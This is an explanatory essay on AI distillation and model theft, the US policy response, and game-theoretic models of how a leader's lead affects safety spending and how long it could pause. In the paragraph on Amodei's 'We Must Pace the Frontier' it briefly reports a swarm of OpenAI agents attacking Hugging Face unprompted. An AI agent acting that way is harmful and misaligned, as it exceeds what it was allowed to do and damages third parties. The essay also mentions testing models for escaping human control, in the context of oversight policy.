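In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic asked the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese developers from using restricted chips in foreign data centers, and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. It also suggested that Congress state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and make it easier for companies to share information about them. It wanted the government to promote American AI abroad but did not ask for research subsidies.

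In the paper's scenario for 2028 in which the government does what Anthropic asks, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the alternative scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The scenarios explain why Anthropic wants these policies, but they aren't independent evidence that the policies would produce such a long lead.

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major American response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios promised that the government would tell companies who was trying to copy them and how, help them coordinate, and work with them to develop good defensive practices.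 The memo's only commitment on penalties was to "explore a range of measures".

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract American models, along with the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote whether to restrict American exports to them, and the president could freeze their assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

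Congress has moved further on chips than on distillation. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval they still needed, agreed on 3 December. The distillation bill is not one of the three, although the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) had asked in June for Congress to include it in the defense bill with them. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

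| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centers | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defense bill |
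| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign copiers and allow sanctions against them | Passed by a House committee in April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation | Announced in October |

The AI developers aren't solely responsible for the chip bills. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had helped get a similar measure removed from the defense bill. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers thought spying allegations involving Nvidia had made the new limits more likely to pass.

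### Do the leaders exaggerate the threat?

Companies that want protection gain from exaggerating the importance of copying. Sanctions on a Chinese developer would hurt a low-priced competitor even if most of its progress came from its own research. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the White House memo reveals American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the copied companies.

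Three American agencies backed the companies' main accusation in September, so the companies are no longer its only source. But Toner had told the Senate that distillation probably isn't the main reason Chinese developers stay close to the leaders, and that other causes, including genuine innovation, matter at least as much. Stopping distillation might therefore help the leaders less than they expect.

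Interconnected, a technology newsletter whose author had recently visited most of China's leading AI developers, makes this argument more specifically. It says independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI copy mainly because they lack good training data, while Alibaba and ByteDance can get data from their other businesses. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay experts to produce training data, but such firms are fairly easy to set up if developers are willing to pay, so ending distillation would set developers back only temporarily. Five of the six companies the agencies named in September are independent developers, which fits the argument, but the sixth is Alibaba.

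Interconnected also suggests that allowing some distillation could keep followers behind, because a model trained on another model's answers can't surpass it. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, by contrast fears that China will stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, then use the money it saved to overtake the United States (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Whether a copier could do that depends on how good its own researchers are and whether it can buy enough chips with the savings.

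The leaders have answers to some of these objections. Anthropic's paper attributes China's progress to talented researchers and access to American chips as well as to copying. Some critics say that chip limits will push China to build its own chips sooner. Anthropic replies that China launched its main chip programs years before the limits, and that those programs show little sign of catching up.

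In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also asked for rules that would restrict the company. He wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and he wants the government to be able to block models that fail. This is some evidence that Anthropic wants more than protection from competitors. But the rules would also apply to its American rivals, so Anthropic would lose less than if it accepted the same limits alone.

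### How a ban could hurt lawful research

Academics often use outputs from commercial models in research, and a badly written law could discourage such work. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws are probably too weak to stop industrial-scale copying, but that the House bill needs changes to spare legitimate research.

According to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, critics say the bill relies too heavily on whether someone broke a company's terms of service. A company writes those terms and can change them, so it could influence which foreign firms become eligible for federal sanctions. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source and safety research, and a public summary of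 the evidence for each accusation. With these changes, the bill would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic reported, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Sanctions could also hurt American companies that have copied nothing. Just Security warns that cloud providers would have to check their customers for links to a listed developer. Companies that have built products on freely available Chinese models might not know whether they could keep using them.

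Toner worries that measures aimed only at distillation could take attention away from worse threats. If a leading developer moves its investigators from Chinese cyberattacks to Chinese distillation, it may protect its revenue but make the public less safe. Toner prefers measures that help with both, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for all kinds of misuse.

### What the government may want in return

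Officials who help protect a model will want to know what it can do. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could otherwise know more about unreleased American models than American officials do. Toner argues that companies shouldn't use the fear of copying as an excuse to hide risks. Companies could share the results of safety tests, their reasons for thinking a model is safe enough, and how far they have automated their own research. Little of this would help a follower build a model, so such oversight needn't make copying easier.

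The government may also want more control. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would require AI companies to take care to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws, which could make it more attractive to developers. Officials who treat a model as a national asset might also restrict who can buy it.

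Some of the government's demands could make a leading developer less cautious. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes a presidential memorandum that combines protection against distillation with faster military use of AI. The memorandum also requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling or changing an AI system that the military depends on. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a system couldn't withdraw it without that approval. Officials who protect a company because they want the United States to stay ahead are also unlikely to welcome its decision to pause.

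Anthropic nevertheless argues that protection from copying makes it easier for developers to be cautious. It says that when Chinese rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Representative George Whitesides, the other sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that every month without theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs".

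The leader could use the extra months for safety work, but none of the chip bills would require that, and it could instead raise its prices or build a stronger model. Slowing China also wouldn't slow the leader's American competitors, who may be only a few months behind. Rules like those Amodei proposed would do more to make it easier for the leader to show restraint, because every leading American developer would have to follow them. Antitrust guidance on sharing security information would do much less, because it would let OpenAI and Anthropic warn each other about fraudulent accounts but probably wouldn't let them agree to delay their next models.

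## How a shorter lead and a smaller prize affect safety choices

If a leader is thinking of testing a new model for another three months, what it could lose by waiting depends on how much it gains from being first, which economists call the prize, and on the chance that a rival overtakes it in the meantime. Copying reduces the prize, because a rival will soon have a similar model anyway. But copying also brings the rival closer, which makes it more likely to overtake the leader during a delay.

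Suppose being first is worth $10 billion, and three months of testing would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing first place. The expected cost of the delay is $2 billion. If the testing would save the leader $1 billion by preventing accidents, the leader skips it. If copying cuts the prize to $4 billion, the expected cost falls to $0.8 billion and the leader does the testing. But if copying also brings the rival so close that the delay adds 50 points to the chance of losing, the expected cost is $2 billion again and the leader skips the testing.

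### The lead as a time budget

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China in AI, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own models safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. Amodei favored chip limits because they lengthen the lead without requiring American developers to go faster.

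Delaying a release by six months for safety work would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but all of a six-month lead. If a developer with a six-month lead used only a quarter of it, the delay would be about six weeks.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

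In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers needed more of this time soon. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps depend on rivals.

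*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November. It rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Instead, it proposes a law that would make developers wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed its next big training run by six weeks.

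The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives its median forecasts:

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

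By contrast, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and all the forecasts are very uncertain. But a developer clearly can't use the length of its announced delay to measure how much time it gains for safety.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would continue as slowly as they could without losing.

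If Amodei is right, copying could determine whether there is enough time. The 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to gain from government protection is about as long as the extra time Amodei wants. If Lifland is right, even that lead would be much too short, and preventing copying matters mainly for the strength of the United States' negotiating position.

### Would a smaller prize slow the race?

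Jordan's suggestion that better security might speed up the race also applies to governments. In an online forum post, another writer argued that if the loser of a race could steal the winner's model, winning would be worth less and losing would do less harm. Both sides would have less reason to race, and better security could restore that reason. The writer offered this as a possible side effect and didn't claim that it outweighed the benefits of better security.

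A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that gaining one may require AI that is far ahead of everyone else's, and that such a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal or distill models. People who want their country to race often expect the winner to gain this advantage, so a government that accepted the argument would expect to gain less by racing.

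One reply is that a theft could start a race. A participant in a forum debate imagined China stealing a company's poorly protected model, which makes AI research ten times faster. The American government then secures the company, but China's research is also much faster, so the United States races to stay ahead. If the company had been secure from the beginning, the government would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

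Another participant gave a numerical example in which a leader is about eight months from building AI far beyond human ability and its rival has a fifth of its computing power. If the rival has the leader's current model, the leader can't rule out losing in as little as five months, because nobody knows exactly how much work remains. If the rival must first build a similar model itself, the leader can be fairly confident of having at least 17 months, and could spend much of that time on safety and negotiation.

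These arguments concern different kinds of copying. After a single theft, each side still has a lot to lose by coming second with the next model. The prize shrinks much more if both sides expect the copying to continue. Distillation therefore fits the smaller-prize argument better than theft does, at least for a company that cares mainly about revenue. A government that fears a military defeat would keep worrying about losing unless it was very sure of its access to the winner's models.

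### Safety in a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts both effects into one simple model. Each team racing to build a powerful AI has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

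Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it can then expect to get. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the follower from competing, which is Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower.

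| Lead (Δ) | How much a team minds losing (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Copying shortens the leader's lead, Δ, and it also lowers e if the loser can soon copy the winner's AI. If both fall by the same proportion, safety stays the same. In the table, copying that cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 and e from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 60%, because the lead shrinks proportionally more than e. The chance would have stayed at 40% if e had also fallen to a third of its original value.

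In the model, learning how close a rival is can make the race either safer or more dangerous. When capabilities are private, each team knows only its own, and a strong team can be careful because it will probably win. With two teams, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e = 1, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. But with capabilities between 0 and 1 and e = 0.5, the chance is 56% when they are private and 42% when they are public.

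In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a lead of k in performance gives a team a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1 and an 88% chance if m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team gains more by cutting corners.

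Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when teams' capabilities become public, teams that turn out to be far apart compete less, while teams that turn out to be close cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger unless even a small lead nearly decides the race. A leader that discovers copying usually learns that its rival is closer, or will stay closer, than it had thought, so it is likely to cut safety sharply. A leader that discovers its rival can do little without copying may instead learn that the rival is further behind than it had thought.

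The same paper found that races are more dangerous when the loser's safety also matters a lot. Each side then bears the whole burden of its precautions, but they give it only part of the protection it needs. A follower that copies a leader's model and removes its safeguards could put the leader in this position, because even a very careful leader would remain exposed to the copy.

Followers also choose how careful to be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the countries are extremely hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower risks using the unsafe technology to get ahead, so the danger falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Helping a follower catch up could therefore reduce the danger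 when hostility is extreme but increase it when hostility is moderate.

### What if everyone shared everything?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several AI developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each wants to finish early, both to profit sooner and to improve its chance of becoming the market leader. But faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all.

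Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay by everyone would reduce the total risk. (Strictly, V measures cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small.) If one of N developers speeds up enough to finish a month earlier, it adds only V/N to the risk, because the others haven't changed their speed. It gains r from getting its profits sooner. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance at the prize, where κ is how much a month's head start improves its odds and π is the prize's share of everything the developers could earn. Each developer speeds up until the added risk equals the gain:

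V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3%, so a developer won't accept another month of delay if it would cut the risk by less than that.

If every developer publishes its results immediately, they all work from the same frontier, and extra research by one makes them all finish earlier by the same amount. Nobody's chance of winning changes, so the κ term disappears. One developer's extra research also moves the shared frontier only 1/N as far as if all N had done it, so the added risk and the time saved are both 1/N as large. The developer now compares V/N with r/N, which gives V = r. It will accept a month of delay that cuts the risk by only 0.25%, as it would under a rule that set one speed for everyone to maximize their joint payoff.

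| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers race, but the prize's share is half as large | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers, no reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers share everything immediately | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
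| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The period starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Spending 0.06% on research would be close to a halt.

These figures are illustrative. Gan assumed the 50% and chose κ so that the model would produce it. The 75% is also an assumption, taken from the AI Futures Project. When Gan assumed 25% instead, full sharing still reduced the chance of catastrophe, to 3.8%, but developers spent 0.72% on research. The model also omits developers' revenue from customers during the period, which would give them another reason to use computing power to serve customers rather than for research.

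Gan names three ways in which real sharing would fall short. A developer that delays publishing has a head start until it publishes. One that keeps some research private can use it to get ahead. Foreign rivals can also read what domestic developers publish. The model leaves this out, which is the most serious of the three problems for a leader worried about Chinese followers.

The table supports the idea that a smaller prize slows a race, but it also shows why copying might not, since copying can turn a distant follower into another serious competitor. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth three times the rest of each one's business. By Gan's formula, each accepts a month of delay only if the delay cuts the risk by at least 5%. If copying adds a third equal competitor and halves the prize, that minimum rises to 5.75%, because the extra competitor slightly more than cancels the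 effect of the smaller prize.

### Why one-way copying is different

Full sharing slows a race partly because a developer that holds back still gets everyone else's results. But a leader that followers copy gets nothing from them. Suppose a follower copies so fast that it is level with the leader, at 60 on the capability scale used earlier. Its own research would add 1 point a month. If the leader stops for a month, the follower reaches 61 and the leader stays at 60. Under full sharing, the leader would also reach 61.

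One-way copying takes away the leader's chance to pull ahead but leaves it at risk of falling behind. The follower keeps its own results to itself, so it still has a reason to race. If the follower had no research of its own, both would stop when the leader did, and the leader could slow down almost as safely as under full sharing.

Competitors that aren't copying the leader could also overtake it. In Gan's model, when one of three developers cuts its research from 50% to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

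### When would a leader slow down for a rival?

Gan's developers choose one speed and keep it, but the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it becomes possible whenever the more capable AI is beyond what safety research can handle. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

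The result depends on the risk of disaster from racing:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't keep each other to a safe pace.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or advance together at the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, staying at the safe pace is stable and an endless race isn't.

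When the companies hold back, the leader may pause and let the follower catch up because it expects the follower to slow down too. Both then continue at the safe pace. But if the leader's AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long.

In the middle range, what the leader expects its rival to do matters most. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that will race regardless earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. That loss is enough to keep both companies racing, even though both would be better off at the safe pace.

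Copying can sometimes make restraint easier. In an extension of the model, the follower does no research of its own and instantly matches every advance the leader makes. The leader's profit would then grow at α − β rather than α when it raced, and the follower would slow down whenever the leader did. The leader would therefore choose the safe pace over an endless race whenever the risk was above (1 − g)(α − β), without having to trust anyone.

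Secrecy, by contrast, makes it harder for companies to keep to the safe pace. In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases its AI, after a delay. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range, the companies can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Keeping the best models internal lengthens the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside companies could shorten it.

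An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), looked at companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at a definite point, because whichever company stops first knows that the other will follow. If the rival learns of the stop late, it keeps going in the meantime and gains an advantage. With a long enough delay, neither company may ever stop, even though both would if each could be sure that the other would too.

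Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When companies only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, because waiting for confirmation now has little downside. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only once detection is even faster.

Copying gives the follower some of this information. One participant in the forum debate about stolen models thought that a race would be calmer if major countries could access each other's models, because none of them would have to fear a secret breakthrough. Others objected that stealing an AI model gives the thief the model itself, unlike counting a rival's nuclear weapons, which doesn't give a country more weapons. Copying also doesn't reassure a worried leader, because a follower that queries or steals the leader's model learns what the leader can do, while the leader learns nothing about the follower's secret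 work.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also trade some of its knowledge for restraint by a follower. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), proposes that the leader share some discoveries with a follower that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power in return for promising not to build nuclear weapons.

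Paying the follower to stay out of the race wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. Once the follower is too far behind to compete, the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a follower that expects this won't agree to the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to restart the race if the leader breaks the deal. It also helps the follower avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. The model doesn't include spending on safety, but Stafford and Trager expect that a leader facing no competitor would be under less pressure to cut corners.

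When the rewards for winning are high, a deal in which the leader offers the follower something in return for restraint works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is far behind can't threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to offer it anything. Copying could bring such a follower close enough to bargain with. But it could also prevent the deal, because a follower that can already take what it wants has less reason to promise restraint.

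The leader would have to offer something the follower can't easily copy, such as training methods or practical help. Safety methods might be a good start, since a leader loses little by giving them away. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's. But a race could undo part of their benefit. In Gan's model, if three racing developers each raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

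## How long a leader can pause when its rival depends on copying

People who want American AI developers to slow down often hear that Chinese developers would take the lead, and that those developers owe much of their progress to copying American models. *America First*, a newsletter essay by mtslive, notes that these claims seem to be in tension. If followers advance by copying the leader, they will run short of new things to copy when it stops, so restraint by one country could slow everyone without a treaty. The essay admits that this is speculation.

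AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the same argument to support American regulation. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill or steal, and weaker algorithms to steal. The group estimated that China was four to eight months behind in August 2026 but would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The time available for safety work would then be longer than the lead.

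The argument works only if all the leading American developers stop. If Anthropic stopped alone, its followers could copy OpenAI instead. "The leader" below therefore means the leading country's developers together. They would also have to hold back models they had already trained, because followers could copy each new release.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expressed this argument as a formula. Each month, the follower gains *a* points of capability from its own research and closes a share *δ* of the capability gap, *G*, by learning from the leader, so its total monthly progress is *a* + *δG*.

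In the earlier example, the leader is at 60, the follower is at 48, and each gains 2 points a month, so the gap is 12 points and the lead is six months. If the follower gets 3.9 times as much from copying as from its own research, about 0.41 of its 2 points a month come from research and 1.59 from copying, so δ is about 13%.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

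The follower's own research removes the same amount each month, while copying removes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. The solution, starting from a gap of G₀, is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which happens after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. Here δG₀/a is 3.9, and the logarithm of 4.9 is about 1.59. Dividing that by 0.133 gives 12 months, twice the lead.

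| Months after the leader halts | Follower's capability | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 53.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 58.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 60.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The follower would have drawn level in six months if it had kept gaining 2 points a month, but it would have needed 29 months using only its own research.

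The extra six months come entirely from the assumption that copying slows as the gap closes. That is plausible because a follower learns little from answers its own model could have produced. But if the follower could keep gaining 1.59 points a month by copying until the gap was gone, the leader could pause for only six months, however much of the follower's progress came from copying.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that AI developers caught up more in the skills where they had been further behind the best models, a pattern that was clear for 10 of the 12 developers. This fits Gan's assumption, but developers may work hardest on their weaknesses whether or not they copy. Chance could also produce part of the pattern, since a model that scores unusually badly on one test will tend to do better on the next.

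### Copying more and copying faster

Whether copying lengthens or shortens a possible pause depends on what else stays the same. Suppose the leader knows that its lead is six months and that the follower is keeping pace, but not how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. The more of it that does, the less the follower can do alone, and the longer the leader can pause. If s is the copied share, Gan's formula becomes

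T = lead × [−ln(1 − s)] / s

| Copied share of the follower's progress | Follower's own research, points per month | How long a leader with a six-month lead can pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 6 months |
| 50% | 1.0 | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 0.4 | 12 months |
| 95% | 0.1 | 19 months |

The possible pause also depends on how easy copying is. If the gap stays at 12 points and the follower's own research still adds 0.41 points a month, doubling the share of the gap that the follower closes each month shortens the pause from 12 months to about 8. Halving that share lengthens the pause to about 16 months.

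A leader can pause for longer than it thought if it discovers that its rival has been copying more than it realized, but for less time if copying becomes easier. The claim that "more copying" gives the leader more time could therefore be true in the first case but not the second.

Better defenses against copying help more if the leader keeps working for a while before it pauses. If the leader halves the rate of copying and continues at 2 points a month, the gap widens from 12 points toward 24, but only half of that increase comes in the first ten months. At 24 points, the lead is 12 months and the leader can pause for 24 months.

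Gan also ran a fuller model in which the follower's research speeds up as its AI improves and its computing power grows. In this model, halving the rate of copying at the start of a pause raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip limits might, raises it to 13.5 months.

### If the follower steals a model or uses it for research

A follower that steals the leader's current weights can close the gap immediately, instead of closing part of it each month. After that, any pause by the leader lets the follower pull ahead.

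How much that matters depends on what the follower can do next. If its own research still yields 0.41 points a month, a three-month pause puts the follower only 1.2 points ahead. Once the leader returned to 2 points a month, it would retake the lead in less than a month. A short period in second place wouldn't decide the race, though it could still be dangerous if the follower used that time to launch cyberattacks.

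But the stolen model might also be good at AI research. If it made the follower's own research five times as fast, the follower would gain about 2 points a month, as much as the leader did before it stopped. A three-month pause would put the follower 6 points ahead, and the leader couldn't close that gap by going back to its old speed. A stolen model probably wouldn't help a Chinese developer this much, because chips are scarce.

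A follower can use a leader's model for research without stealing it. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that Chinese developers not only distill American models but also use them as tools to speed up their own AI research. Using models this way doesn't become less helpful as the gap closes. If it doubled the pace of the follower's own research to 0.82 points a month, a leader with a 12-point gap could pause for about 8 months instead of 12.

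This makes the copied share harder to interpret. Suppose 80% of a follower's progress depends on the leader's models in some way, but 30 percentage points of that come from using them as research assistants. Only the other 50% would fade during a pause, so a six-month lead would allow a pause of 8.3 months rather than 12. The leader could end the research help by cutting off the follower's access, but pausing development alone wouldn't end it. In the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies would spend all their computing power on serving customers, and a follower with fraudulent accounts could be one of those customers.

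The risk of theft can also be a reason to pause. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from being able to keep out state hackers, so if they race to build AI that surpasses people, China could have it right afterward. If they slowed down to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. In the example, a leader that expects a theft within a year loses much less by pausing at 60 than by racing to 84 and having that model stolen.

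### A leader that slows down without stopping

If the leader slows down instead of halting, the follower slows down too, but never below the speed of its own research. Call the leader's new speed v. The gap moves toward

(v − a) / δ

If v is greater than a, the gap settles at a positive number and the leader stays ahead. If v is less than a, the gap settles at a negative number, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

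In the example, a leader that cut its speed from 2 points a month to 1 would stay ahead. The follower would gradually slow to the same speed, and the gap would settle at about 4.5 points. A leader that cut its speed to 0.2 points a month would progress more slowly than the follower could through its own research, and would lose its lead after about 16 months.

Even a leader that stays ahead uses up some of the time it could later pause for. With a gap of 4.5 points, it could halt for less than 7 months, compared with 12 at the start. A government that slows its developers now and plans to stop them completely when models become more dangerous has to allow for the shorter pause.

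Gan used the fuller model, which covers the same dangerous period as the earlier model of several developers, to calculate how much the leader could slow down. The leader keeps its lead if it uses at least 0.85% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.06%, the share recommended in the earlier model for developers with no foreign rival, the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

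Going as slowly as possible isn't the leader's safest choice in this model, because the follower could also cause a catastrophe and does less safety research. If both countries race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader keeps its usual safety spending and cuts capability research to 0.85%, the chance is 72%. If it cuts capability research to 2.5% instead, the chance is 57%, the lowest for any constant share, because the leader finishes sooner and the follower spends less time with very capable AI.

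If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. But this estimate assumes the danger from both countries ends once one of them completes the dangerous period, for example because it can then protect everyone. If the follower instead remains dangerous until it has also finished, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the follower adopts better safety methods, and on how long the leader can wait.

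### Why growing computing power shortens the time

A pause on research doesn't stop companies from installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research speed doubles every year even before its AI improves. For a pause that starts now, the 12-month catch-up time in the fuller model already includes this growth.

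The growth in the follower's computing power matters more if both countries agree to pause. The capability gap stays the same while both comply, but the later a follower secretly restarted, the more computing power it would have to close the gap. In Gan's calculations, it would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarted after one year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two. An inspection system that took ten months to discover a restart would be fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later.

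Better methods could shorten the time further. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to greater computing power. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the computing power needed to reach some modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. When a leader pauses, its best model becomes a fixed target, and followers may find ways to reach it with less computing power each year. The largest savings were for much weaker models, though, so the computing power needed to match the leader might not fall nearly as fast.

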